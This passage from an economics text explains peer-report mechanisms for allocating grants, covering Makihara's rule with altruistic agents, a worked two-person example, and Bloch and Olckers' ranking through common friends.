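The owners in Amravati had little opportunity to make such deals, because they did not know what the meeting was about until they arrived, and they answered behind screens. In a programme that ran every year, neighbours would know what to expect, so their answers would probably be less accurate than those Hussam and colleagues collected.

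### Awards that also benefit the neighbours

Neighbours may also gain from a good choice. If the best shopkeeper gets the grant, the whole street may have a better shop. Makihara gives agent i the payoff

vᵢxᵢ + αᵢ Σ vⱼxⱼ, summing over all j other than i,

where xᵢ is i's share of the good, vᵢ is how productively i would use it, and αᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much i benefits from other people's success.

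Let Ada's productivity be 0.9 and Ben's 0.6, let both know this, and let α be ½ for both. The principal asks each of them who is better. If they agree, that person gets everything. If each names the other, nobody gets anything. If each claims to be better, both get a third and the principal destroys the rest. The payoffs are:

| | Ada's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both name Ada | 0.90 | 0.45 |
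| Both name Ben | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Each claims to be better | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Each names the other | 0 | 0 |

Ada does better by naming herself, whatever Ben does. Ben can work this out, so he names her too, which gives him 0.45 rather than 0.35. The principal finds the better candidate while assuming nothing about their beliefs except that each expects the other to be rational.

The shares in a dispute depend on α. If α is only 0.1, each agent gets one eleventh and the principal destroys the remaining nine elevenths. Ada's advantage from contesting a false claim by Ben then falls from 0.10 to 0.03, so a little spite or confusion could easily outweigh it. The principal also needs to know α quite accurately, which seems unlikely in a village.

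In larger groups, Makihara's rule needs two people who know everyone's productivity, but one is enough if agents never rule out any possibility about what the others know or will do. If nobody knows everyone, the principal can find the largest block of agents that contains two people who both know all its members, and give the good to the best agent in that block. If the block covers 30 of 50 households, the recipient is at worst the 21st best of the 50. If the principal wants the largest total payoff instead of the best recipient, and some agents benefit more than others from their neighbours' success, the rule works only where everyone knows everyone.

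### Comparisons by common friends

In most villages people can judge only those they know. Bloch and Olckers (2022) study when this local knowledge is enough to rank everyone, assuming villagers care only about their own place in the ranking.

To rank the whole village reliably, the planner needs someone to compare each pair of villagers, because if two people are next to each other in the true order, comparing them with others cannot show which of the two is poorer. Neither member of a pair can judge it, so every two villagers must have a friend in common. The network that achieves this with the fewest friendships is shaped like a windmill, with one person who is friends with everyone and the others in pairs of friends. With 21 households, it has 30 of the 210 possible friendships. But the person at the centre then decides all 190 comparisons that do not involve her, so the ranking depends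 heavily on her being well informed and fair.

Suppose the planner gives a grant to the person whom the judges call poorer than everyone else. Nobody takes part in the comparisons that decide their own case, so the rule is DIC. Two people cannot both win, because a judge has called one of them poorer than the other. If the reports contradict each other, there may be no winner, and the planner then keeps the grant.

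With ten grants, the natural rule is to give one to everyone reported to have at most nine poorer neighbours. Honest and accurate reports always produce exactly ten such people. Contradictory reports can produce up to 19, because judges may say that Ada is poorer than Ben, Ben poorer than Cai and Cai poorer than Ada. If the planner then picked ten of the 19, a villager could gain by lying to remove others from the list. To keep the rule DIC, the planner must have 19 grants available, even though she expects to hand out ten.
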